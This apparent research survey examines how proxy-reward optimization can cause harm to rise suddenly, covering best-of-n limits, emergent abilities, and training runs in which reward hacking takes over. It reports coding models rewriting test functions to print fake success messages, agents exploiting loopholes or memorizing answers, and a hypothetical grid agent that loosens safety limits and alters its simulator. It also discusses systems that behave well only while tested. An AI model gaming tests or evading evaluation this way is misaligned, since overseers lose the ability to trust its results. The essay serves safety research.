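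They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score over a range of *n* up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √*M*. The two logarithmic laws fit almost equally well in that experiment, since ln *M* explained 99.0%, but √(ln *M*) fit better for the larger proxies. The fits were weaker when random noise had changed about a third of the labels.

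The advice is only a rough guide to setting a limit. With 300,000 comparisons, ln(*pM*) is 12.6 if every answer is relevant to every prompt and 8.0 if one in a hundred is. Nobody can measure *p* directly, and Aouad and colleagues describe it as a stylized quantity. The fits also concern the height of the peak rather than the budget at which it occurs. The theoretical guarantee assumes an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its expected true reward given the data. Optimizing harder for such a proxy can't lower the expected true reward, so the theory explains why the gain stops growing but not why it falls. For escalation, the useful lesson is that ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

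### Safety violations in robot control

A gold score combines everything good and bad about an answer. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts safety violations separately, so it is closer to a toxicity trial. A model controls a simulated robot arm that must move objects without breaking safety rules, such as not touching human hands. Every five control steps, the model proposes *N* short sequences of actions. A verifier program simulates each sequence and scores it, giving equal weight to safety and progress, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence. Khattar and colleagues made the verifier unreliable, either by adding noise to the predicted positions of objects or by making the arm in its simulation respond too weakly or too strongly.

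Across all 60 tasks and all three kinds of verifier error, raising *N* from 1 to 75 reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect verifier, the share fell to 4.5%. Verifier errors therefore prevented most of the possible improvement in safety, but harm did not rise overall.

Results did get worse on some groups of tasks. On the hardest human-safety tasks, with an over-responsive simulated arm, violations rose from 10% (5 of 50 episodes) at *N* = 30 to 18% (9 of 50) at *N* = 75, a difference that chance could easily produce. Extending the comparison to 18 repetitions per task gave a similar rise, from 13% to 20%. Khattar and colleagues acknowledge that they picked these groups after seeing the results, and that some curves partly recovered. With noisy object positions, the robot safely completed 56% of the same tasks at *N* = 5, 48% at *N* = 30 and 56% again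 at *N* = 75.

Violations that the verifier failed to predict did become more common as *N* grew. For 40 of the tasks, Khattar and colleagues reused saved proposals made with noisy object positions and kept only those that the verifier considered safe. Choosing the most promising of the remaining proposals led to 95 undetected unsafe choices at *N* = 5 and 161 at *N* = 75. Undetected unsafe choices also became more common with the other two kinds of error. A larger search evidently avoids more of the dangers that the verifier can recognize, but it also finds more unsafe actions that the verifier misses. A team that tracks only total violations could see them fall while the kind it can't filter out becomes more common.

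The step limit for best-of-n applies only to a single choice from a given situation, so repeated selection also weakens it. Doubling *N* can at most double the probability of each choice, but an episode of 200 control steps contains up to 40 choices. Over the whole episode, doubling *N* could therefore make a particular sequence of actions up to 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as likely.

Reward and safety can also diverge in language models that act as agents. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts simple grid worlds designed for safety research. Reinforcement learning reliably raised the reward the agent could observe, but it did not improve a hidden measure of safety and sometimes made it worse.

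### When strong optimization ends in catastrophe

None of these experiments shows a collapse far below the base policy. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) set out conditions under which such a collapse must happen. They consider an agent that knows its environment well and chooses the policy whose outcomes have the highest expected proxy reward. Their baseline is the best a policy can do with no information about the environment or the true reward. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. They expect a very capable agent with an arbitrary goal to do much worse, because it would rearrange the world to suit that goal. They define catastrophe as an expected true reward below a threshold that lies between the baseline and the level they expect from such an agent.

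One of their examples is a coding agent that manages the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Outages fall while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows, and a team that used outage figures to decide whether to escalate would see only improvement.

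The main theorem is that a proxy must contain at least *D*/*a* bits of information about the true reward to avoid catastrophe. Here *a* is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over possible environments. *D* is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin whose probability of heads is the safety threshold and a coin whose probability of heads is roughly the true reward that an agent with an arbitrary goal would achieve. With a threshold of 0.5 and an arbitrary-goal reward of 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *a* is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. The label on a comparison carries at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, almost eight times as many as in Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset.

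We divide by *a* because the agent works down the proxy's ranking until it reaches an outcome it can bring about. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, the agent will typically pass over about a million others first. The designers don't know in advance where it will stop, so the proxy has to be accurate over a very long list of outcomes.

The proof assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, so knowing that one outcome is bad doesn't help predict the reward of any other. This assumption is severe because a reward model is useful only if it generalizes from the examples it has seen. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups with the same reward and only the groups are independent. They argue that the requirement is still enormous because outcomes in the same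 group should be about equally attainable.

That argument is doubtful for broad groups. Any exact history of a power grid is almost impossible to bring about, but "the grid keeps running" can be achieved in nearly every environment. If groups like this one capture what people care about, *a* is close to 1 and a few bits might meet the theorem's requirement. The theorem therefore shows one way strong optimization can fail, but it doesn't show that real proxies fail this way.

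Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They limit the agent with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the harmless baseline policies. If some of those policies are better than others, some combination of proxy and penalty strength beats the baseline, however little information the designers can provide. Together, the two results describe a curve that can rise above its starting point under moderate optimization and fall to catastrophe under extreme optimization. They don't show where the best setting is or how steeply the curve might fall beyond it, and a team that raises optimization strength in steps needs to know both.

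### Rare events and different methods

Gao and colleagues' smooth curves are averages over many questions, and the curve for a single question can look very different. For one of their questions, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the chosen answer at *n* = 10 was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. At *n* = 100 it was a tornado, which scored −0.34, and at *n* = 30,000 it was a pothole, which scored 0.55. The proxy score never fell as *n* increased, but the gold score rose, fell and rose again. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle, so a rising gold curve can reflect the gold model's mistakes.

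Averages are even worse at revealing rare, severe events. Suppose a harmful output lowers the gold score by 10 points, and its frequency rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. The average falls by about 0.01. In the best-of-n example, going from 2 draws to 10 raises the average by 0.44, which would hide that loss. A gold model trained on ordinary preferences might not even give the harmful output a low score.

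Testers can look for such events directly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, estimates the probability that a model responds to each test query with a specified harmful behaviour. It then uses the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest probability expected in a much larger set of queries. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method could help a team judge whether its current optimization setting is safe for wide release, but it doesn't forecast the risk at a stronger setting.

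KL divergence also isn't a common scale for comparing optimization methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same degree of optimization or overoptimization, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same point. Some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting either reward, while small, targeted changes can transform its behaviour. A KL limit that proved safe with one method is therefore no evidence that the same limit is safe with another. At 4 nats, best-of-n can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most about 0.015%, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning could raise it to as much as 34%.

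## Sudden onset as models grow and training continues

Gao and colleagues found gold-score curves that bend smoothly, but they warned that more capable systems might change abruptly. Most of the evidence for abrupt change comes from experiments that varied model size or training length. Both affect how far a system can push a proxy reward, though neither is one of the three dials on a fixed base policy. A team that loosens constraints over several years will almost certainly change both model size and training length.

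### Sharp drops in true reward as networks grow

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and trained networks of different sizes on each. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment. Harm here means a loss of true reward. As the networks grew, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, the fall was sharp and came with a change in behaviour, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

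Their clearest case concerns cars that join a highway from a ramp. The agent controls a few cars, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy reward is average speed. Small networks let their car merge, which slightly slows the highway traffic. Larger networks stop the car on the ramp. The cars on the highway greatly outnumber it and no longer have to make room, so the average speed rises. But the passengers in the stopped car are stuck, so the average commute gets longer.

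Average speed can rise even as the average commute gets longer, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, and each has 5 kilometres to go. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 travel at 25 metres per second and arrive after 200 seconds. If it stops on the ramp, the other 20 travel at 28 metres per second and arrive after 179 seconds, while the stopped car takes an hour. The average speed rises from 25 to 26.7 metres per second, and the average commute rises from 200 to 341 seconds. This strategy has no halfway version that a slightly larger network might adopt first, because a car that merges slowly holds everyone up.

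The COVID case also shows a sharp transition, but whether the result counts as harm is debatable. The proxy reward covers public health and the economy but leaves out political consequences. Larger networks impose restrictions earlier, which keeps intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a loss because strict rules without visible illness might provoke unrest. Insulin dosing is the one case where true reward fell without a sharp transition. Larger networks further reduce the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they use so much more insulin that the treatment costs more overall.

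Each jump is based on few training runs. Pan and colleagues don't say how many random seeds they used for each network size. For five of the tasks, they also published a set of trained policies that one of them had labelled acceptable or problematic, leaving out the ambiguous ones. Each set contains 10 to 23 policies, and the largest, for the merging task, has 7 problematic policies among its 23. That is enough to show that some networks stop the car and others don't, but too few to locate a threshold precisely or show how often a network of a given size would stop it. A constant command to brake is about the simplest policy a network can represent, so the small networks probably had the capacity for it, but their training didn't produce it.

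Pan and colleagues also tested whether distance from a trusted policy could reveal problematic policies, an idea similar to the proposal to limit KL divergence. Their trusted policy was a small or medium-sized network with acceptable behaviour, and they measured how differently each other policy acted. Three versions of this detector each did well on some tasks. But each also had at least one task where it rated a problematic policy as more distant than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In the merging case, the best version scored 71% and the worst 53%.

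### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of similar jumps in language models, and researchers have argued about them since. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of short addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until the model reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. Some prompting methods were emergent too. Asking a model to reason step by step beat ordinary prompting only in models of about 100 billion parameters.

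Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that researchers had created many of these jumps by their choice of metric. Suppose the probability of getting one digit right rises smoothly with model size. A test that gives credit only if all *L* digits are right measures that probability to the power *L*, which stays near zero until the model is large and then rises sharply. Counting the wrong digits in the same outputs gives a smooth curve.

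They confirmed this on GPT-3's arithmetic. The jump disappeared when they counted the errors in each answer. It also shrank when they ran more tests, which showed that small models had low but non-zero accuracy. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a large set of benchmarks, had appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. Almost any rising curve can also look like a jump when the gap between model sizes is wide. They had only four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

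Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that real emergence is impossible. Wei and colleagues had already raised the problem with metrics, but thought it only partly explained the jumps, because it doesn't explain why models become able to do the intermediate steps, and because some jumps occur on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps.

### A harmful act with twenty steps

The reply has a further limitation when applied to harm. Suppose an AI agent must get 20 steps right in a row to steal a company's data, and one mistake ends the attempt. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole theft succeeds with probability *p*²⁰. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula to show how small gains in accuracy per step let a model complete much longer tasks.

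| Reliability per step | Probability that the whole act succeeds | Completed acts expected in 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0001% | 0.003 |
| 0.60 | 0.004% | 0.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 2 |
| 0.80 | 1% | 35 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 365 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1,075 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 2,454 |

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument fully explains the shape of this curve. The model improves steadily, as a tester would see by counting successful steps, but the company loses its data only if the whole sequence succeeds. The all-or-nothing score therefore tracks harm accurately, even though it tracks ability poorly. Counting steps instead improves the forecast, but the harm still arrives just as suddenly.

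The probability of the whole act grows by the largest factor while it is still too low for testers to detect. If each new setting halves the share of steps that fail, from 40% to 20%, 10% and 5%, that probability grows by factors of about 315, 11 and 3. A team waiting for the first completed theft would usually see none in 3,000 attempts when 40% of steps fail, and about 35 in the same number of attempts at the next setting.

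The team could get a warning by measuring single steps. At a reliability of 0.60, about 1,800 out of 3,000 single steps would succeed, which is enough to measure. The formula would then give the risk at any reliability the team thought the next setting might reach. It also shows that from a reliability of 0.90, success on the whole act can grow at most eightfold, because it can't exceed 100%.

To take such measurements, testers would start the model at each step in turn, as if all the earlier ones had gone well. They should report the steps separately, because an average can hide one very unreliable step. Suppose 19 of the steps have a reliability of 0.99 and the last has 0.01. The average is 0.94, which would suggest a success rate of about 30%. The true rate is 0.8%, and it would jump to 82% once the last step also reached 0.99.

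The formula also assumes that steps are independent and that the model can't recover from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested how well real models fit the first assumption. They gave each model a dictionary of words with numbers attached, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, got the total wrong more than half the time within 15 turns. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have stayed right 86% of the time. Part of the reason is that models make more mistakes when they see their own earlier ones. Testers who measured only single steps, with no earlier mistakes in view, would therefore overestimate the danger from such a model.

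Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when asked to carry out several in one turn without writing out any reasoning. Its reasoning version, R1, completed over 100, and GPT-5 completed over 2,100 in the same 2025 comparison. A team that had measured a model without reasoning would have badly underestimated the same system with reasoning switched on.

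Recovery from mistakes can have a similar effect. If an agent with a per-step reliability of 0.80 learns to notice a failure and try once more, its per-step reliability rises to 0.96, and its chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 1% to 44%. Per-step tests without retries would show no change. They also measure only ability, and a system that can complete all 20 steps may never attempt them.

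### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Later experiments suggest that better metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted scores on two multiple-choice exams against each model's pre-training loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Performance rose sharply once the loss fell below a certain level, even when the metric was the probability the model gave to the right answer, which can change gradually. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that continuous metrics remove only some of the discontinuities.

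Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that fits both sides of the debate. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using hundreds of random seeds, which set each network's starting values and the order of its data. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some networks having learned a method that worked on longer numbers and the others failing almost completely. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded mostly rose gradually. But a researcher who trained one network per size would see a sudden leap when a run happened to succeed.

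The clusters remained under a continuous measure of error. There was also one real threshold, since no network with fewer than three layers ever succeeded. A similar split appeared when Zhao and colleagues erased the last part of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and retrained it 80 times on a mix of news and exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most of the 80 models couldn't answer in the required format. With 10%, they split into two groups, and with more than 20%, they all scored roughly as well as guessing or better.

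A team can learn a lot about one trained model from 3,000 of its outputs, but they are like 3,000 measurements of a single patient in a drug trial. If the next setting requires a new training run, the team needs to know how often runs produce harmful models, and each run counts as one patient. Suppose the chance of a harmful run at most doubles between settings, and the team wants to keep it below 10% at the next setting. By the earlier rule, the team needs about 60 harmless runs at the current setting, which few developers could afford for a large model. If it instead trains one model at each of three successive settings, where the true chances of harm are 10, 20 and 40%, it will see three harmless models 43% of the time.

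The same randomness might explain the jumps that Pan and colleagues found. If networks of every size sometimes learn to stop the car, and larger ones do so more often, expected harm could rise gradually with size even though each network either merges or doesn't. They did too few runs per size to distinguish this from a real threshold.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also states that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are, and can't yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) gives some grounds for optimism in very small models. Howe trained 30 two-layer networks with identical settings and different seeds until they acquired induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came after it last time. The ability appeared suddenly, after between 5,650 and 7,400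 training steps. One of its components, a part of the network that attends to the previous token, formed earlier, and Howe could then predict when the ability would arrive, typically 975 steps ahead. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but typically gave only 50 steps' notice.

Howe found that the networks got slightly better at copying before the jump, but this early improvement did not help predict when the jump would come. That counts against relying on per-step tests of behaviour. Howe also designed a second artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, and trained ten networks that could not acquire induction. The internal signal gave a false alarm in all ten. Requiring some early copying as well as the internal signal removed the false alarms. This kind of forecast needs a known ability with a known mechanism,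 and testers will rarely have either for a form of harm they have not yet seen.

### When hacking takes over during training

Training time tracks optimization strength more closely than model size does, because each further step of reinforcement learning pushes the same network towards a higher proxy reward. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs in which language models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters learned to solve programming problems. The environments contained loopholes that let a model collect the reward without a correct solution, and a detector recorded every attempt that used one. Harm in this experiment is therefore the probability that an attempt uses a loophole. The paper defines the onset of harm as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts do so.

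The rate of hacking before training poorly predicted the onset. Some models that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach the halfway point than others that had hardly hacked. With the same starting model, the onset shifted when Deng and colleagues changed the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem or the order of the problems. It also varied between runs that differed only in their random seed. A low rate of harm at the start of training therefore does not guarantee that harm will stay low for long.

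Deng and colleagues could nevertheless predict the onset fairly well. For each problem, their simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack or anything else. At each step it draws a batch of attempts from these probabilities, then adjusts them using rules fitted to ten real training runs of the smaller model. A hack on one problem can also make hacks on others more likely. They simulated eight ways of training the larger model, and the predicted median onset was off by 11% on average, compared with 24% when it was estimated from five real runs of that model. They then used the simulator to find orders of problems that allowed training to continue almost twice as long before hacking took over.

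For escalation, this may be the most encouraging result so far, because it predicts a sudden onset in a larger model from failures in a smaller one. The small runs serve roughly the same purpose as animal studies before a drug trial. But the method works only for loopholes that a detector can recognize, and the simulator needs data from some runs that go wrong. The median onset at 50% is also far too late for most safety purposes. A team would want to know when hacking passes 1%, and an accurate forecast of the 50% point doesn't establish that.

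The evidence on how abruptly broader misbehaviour develops is more mixed. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow fault, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. In the reinforcement learning experiments of *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), graders rewarded incorrect answers, and misalignment increased as training went on. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarizes fine-tuning experiments in which models became misaligned in this way within a narrow window of training steps. According to that summary, Arnold and Lörch found that the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data pull on the model's parameters, peaked well before the behaviour changed, so the peak could serve as an early warning.

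These findings needn't conflict. A window that is a small part of a training run may still contain many steps, and a team that saves and tests the model often enough might see a gradual rise inside it. The team can also return to an earlier saved version of the model, whereas a trial team can't return a patient to an earlier state.

### The order in which Goodhart failures appear

If the various ways in which a proxy can fail appeared in a fixed order, a team could treat the mild ones as a warning of the severe ones. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, an informal survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, propose such an order. They distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law and suggest that, roughly speaking, they start to appear at successively higher levels of optimization:

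- Regressional: the proxy contains noise, so the options with the best scores are partly just lucky. A team that picks basketball players by height will be somewhat disappointed with them.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together without one causing the other. Carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain.
- Extremal: strong optimization leads to unusual options, where the link between proxy and goal no longer holds.
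- Adversarial: some agent deliberately manipulates the proxy.

Their reasons apply most directly to the last two forms. Weak optimization stays among ordinary options, so testers may see no sign of an extremal failure until the system reaches very different ones. Adversaries that arise from the system's own optimization can exist only when that optimization is powerful, and a sensible adversary would wait until testing is over. Stepwise escalation would then fail however gradual the harm curve was, because every test would find no harm.

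Some of the evidence fits this order. Independent noise in a proxy lowers the benefit of optimization from the first step, while the fall in Gao and colleagues' gold scores, an extremal failure, came only later. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar progression in current systems. Models first exploit surface features such as length and flattery, then fake the reasoning behind their answers, then exploit the biases of whatever judges them, and finally tamper with tests or tools. But these stages classify reports about many different systems, and nobody has shown one system going through all of them as its makers increased optimization strength.

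Other evidence contradicts the order. With heavy-tailed proxy rewards, the most extreme outputs dominate at the weakest optimization, so an extremal failure can come first. Deng and colleagues trained models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters to exploit loopholes in programming tests, and Wang and colleagues would probably put such exploits at or near the top of their scale. A weak system can evidently reach an advanced failure if the opportunity is readily available.

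For the ideal KL-penalized policy, we can calculate the order in which failures take over from the earlier formula for the takeover point, λ = ln(1/*p*)/*s*, where *p* is a failure's base probability and *s* is its score advantage over ordinary outputs. Suppose flattery initially occurs in one output in ten and gains 0.5 points, while tampering occurs in one in a thousand and gains 2. On its own, flattery would become as common as ordinary outputs near λ = 4.6. Tampering does so near λ = 3.5, and by λ = 4.6 it makes up 84% of all outputs. If tampering gained only 1 point, it would not match ordinary outputs until λ = 6.9, after flattery. The order thus depends on each failure's base probability and score advantage, and need not match how severe or sophisticated the failures are.

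It can also be hard to say which form a failure takes. The car that stops on the ramp could be a causal failure, since raising the average speed in this way doesn't shorten commutes, or an extremal one, since the behaviour is unlike ordinary driving. Demski and Garrabrant are similarly unsure whether systems that seize control of their own reward signal are a causal failure, an extremal one or a separate form. A team therefore shouldn't conclude from the absence of mild failures that severe ones are far off.

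Demski and Garrabrant also warn that increasing a quantilizer's optimization strength may seem to improve performance while it raises the risk, up to a "possibly sudden" failure. With a fixed base policy, however, the step limit on *q* means the failure can be sudden only if the team takes large steps or its tests miss the harm while it is still small.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) gives a more formal argument about rising capability. It models an AI agent as a worker who divides limited effort among tasks, only some of which the evaluation covers. Wang and Huang conjecture that below some level of capability, the agent gains most by putting all its effort into the tasks. Above that level, because further effort on the tasks brings diminishing returns, it would gain more by making its work harder to evaluate. If the change is sharp enough,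 a more capable agent could leave its designers worse off over some range of capability, which Wang and Huang call a capability trap.

Wang and Huang say explicitly that they have not proved this. The claim rests on the assumption that evaluation covers less as agents become more capable, and they have not verified that the net benefit of manipulation behaves as the argument requires. Even if the threshold exists, harm need not jump there. At the threshold, the benefits of a little manipulation just match its drawbacks, so an agent slightly above it might manipulate only slightly.

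### Why a larger model is not a stronger setting

The limits on how fast harm can grow depend on what stays fixed:

| What the team changes | What stays fixed | Limit on the growth of harm |
|---|---|---|
| *q* or *n*, on a frozen model | Base policy and proxy reward | At most doubles when *q* halves or *n* doubles |
| β, with a new training run | Base policy and proxy reward | Holds for the ideal policy; the trained one can exceed it |
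| Training time | Starting model and proxy reward | None for a whole run |
| Model size | At most the proxy reward | None |

A larger model has a different base policy. An output that the old model produced once in a billion attempts might be common in the new one, and calculations with *q*, *n* or β on the old model would not reveal this. Moving to a larger model is like switching to a new drug, which a trial team would not start at the highest dose patients had tolerated of the old one.

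Model size and training time can also affect true reward differently, although Pan and colleagues treat both as forms of optimization power. One of their Atari proxies put too little weight on smooth movement. They report that true reward under this proxy did not fall as the networks grew, but that it rose and then fell with longer training. A team that had tested only larger networks would have thought the proxy safe.

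A developer can separate these changes by freezing each new model and restarting at *q* = 1 or *n* = 1, so that the first test measures the new base policy alone. But if the sudden change happened during training, the new model will already be harmful at that setting, and testers would have to look for the change in versions saved during the training run.

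## Harm that falls before it returns

Harm can fall as optimization gets stronger and then come back, as it did in the two-band best-of-n example. Wu and Tang's *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found this pattern in real training runs. Two small language models learned to solve programming problems in an environment where they could also rewrite the tests. Both began by trying to cheat, then mostly stopped, and then cheated most of the time.

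### Cheating that stopped and came back

Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) on medium and hard problems from the practice site LeetCode. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models had write access to the function that runs the tests, but were never prompted to use it. Training lasted 200 steps, with 256 attempts per step.

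For roughly the first 10 steps, the models replaced the real tests with invented ones in a large share of attempts, but their own programs usually failed the invented tests. In one case, Phi wrote a program to decide whether two strings are a single edit apart, then added a test that expected "no" for "abc" and "abdc", which are one edit apart.

Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly but seldom succeeded. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, but now the new function only printed a message such as "All tests passed", which earned full marks whatever the program did.

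The same sequence appeared with all five random seeds for both models. After training, Phi cheated on 99.9% of a separate set of problems and Llama on 78.9%. Phi had also lost most of its ability to solve problems without cheating. It solved 1.2% of these problems without write access, while a copy trained without that access solved 15.2%.

A tester who checked the models at steps 5, 10, 15 and 20 would have seen attempts to cheat fall and honest attempts rise, and would naturally have concluded that more training reduces cheating. But nine tenths of the run was still to come. Repeating the run with more seeds would not have corrected the mistake, because every seed showed the same decline. The decline was real, but training had only removed one clumsy way of cheating that earned no reward.

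The reward scheme may explain why. The training algorithm draws 16 attempts at each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A failed rewrite earns 0.5 points, the same as an honest program that compiles but gives wrong answers. If one of the 16 attempts solves the problem, it earns 3.5 points, and training shifts the model towards honest solving. But a function that prints a success message also earns 3.5 points and works on every problem, while a model that honestly solves 15% of problems averages just under 1 point.

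Wu and Tang suspected that cheating returned because honest reward was scarce, and tested this in two ways. First, they replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi then kept solving problems honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still returned to cheating. Second, they limited how many correct solutions could influence each training step to 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating.

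The second experiment is better evidence because it changes how much reward can be earned honestly while keeping the problems the same. Judging by both experiments, a team that trained Phi only on easier problems could have finished training without seeing the failure that harder problems would cause.

### Attempts and successes

In these runs, attempts to cheat were common at first, became less common, and then became dominant, so their frequency was not monotonic. Successful cheating was rare until about step 25 and then took over, which looks much more like a sudden onset than the pattern for attempts does.

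An ideal KL-penalized policy can show the same contrast, so the contrast need not be an artifact of training. Suppose the base policy solves half of the problems honestly in 10% of attempts and never solves the other half. On every problem, 40% of its attempts are rewrites that fail, and one in 10,000 is a rewrite that prints a success message. Failures score 0.5 and successes score 3.5.

| λ (1/β) | All attempts to cheat | Successful cheating | Successes expected in 3,000 outputs |
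|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.01% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.13% | 4 |
| 2 | 22% | 2% | 60 |
| 3 | 34% | 22% | 670 |
| 4 | 48% | 47% | 1,420 |

At first, honest solutions replace the failed rewrites on the easier problems. Later, the printed message becomes the main output on problems the policy can't solve. A team that counted only attempts to cheat would be most reassured at λ = 2, where successful cheating is already 200 times as common as in the base policy. Counting only successes would produce a curve that never falls, but it would miss the clearest early sign of trouble, since 40% of the base policy's outputs try to cheat but do it badly.

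Testers should therefore record both attempted and completed harm. An AI system can try to cause harm and fail, which has no equivalent in a drug trial. If the rate of harm is low because the system is incompetent, that low rate is a poor reason to make it more competent.

### Stronger models and smaller gaps

Harm can also fall from one model to the next. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests, which it could run any number of times. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and hidden tests checked combinations of the same features, which the specification also required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden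 test might use both in one query.

The reward-hacking gap is the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of hidden tests passed. It measures how far the proxy reward overstates the quality of the software. Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, but models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, passed many more of the hidden tests. The gap therefore shrank as general ability rose, although even the strongest models still had one.

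The models in this comparison came from different developers and ran in different programs, with OpenAI's model in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code and several others in OpenCode. Any of these differences could affect the gap. In a comparison of search methods, Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, so a strong model does not always have a small gap.

The gap also mixes cheating with lack of skill. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues found few deliberate exploits. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't handle columns from a joined table. Claude built a compiler under human supervision, using a different test suite. It had a gap of 14.5 points, mainly because it accepted invalid programs, which that suite didn't include.

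A program that doesn't work at all fails both sets of tests and has a gap of zero. Very weak models would therefore look as trustworthy as perfect ones, and the gap should rise with ability before it falls. The models in SpecBench were all good enough to pass the visible tests, so the comparison covers only the range where the gap falls as ability rises.

Optimizing the same agent harder, by giving it more steps to improve its software, did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. In one run, an agent first wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search then selected a 2,900-line table of memorized answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

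An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, shows the trend more clearly. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips, and the researchers tested whether the improvements carried over to training whole models. The gap between success rates on the proxy and the real task grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. In this line of work, reward hacking seems to decrease with greater ability but increase when the same agent is optimized harder.

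### Better understanding or test recognition

Measured harm may fall because the system understands the task better. For example, it may recognize that a database has to work as a whole, or that a security exercise does not permit an attack on strangers. This improvement should carry over to real use. Measured harm may also fall because the system recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently, in which case the improvement may disappear outside the test.

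SpecBench mostly supports better understanding as the explanation. An agent can't pass a hundred hidden tests just by recognizing a test, because it still has to build working software. Test recognition is a greater concern when good behaviour means not doing something, since any system can refrain for the length of a test.

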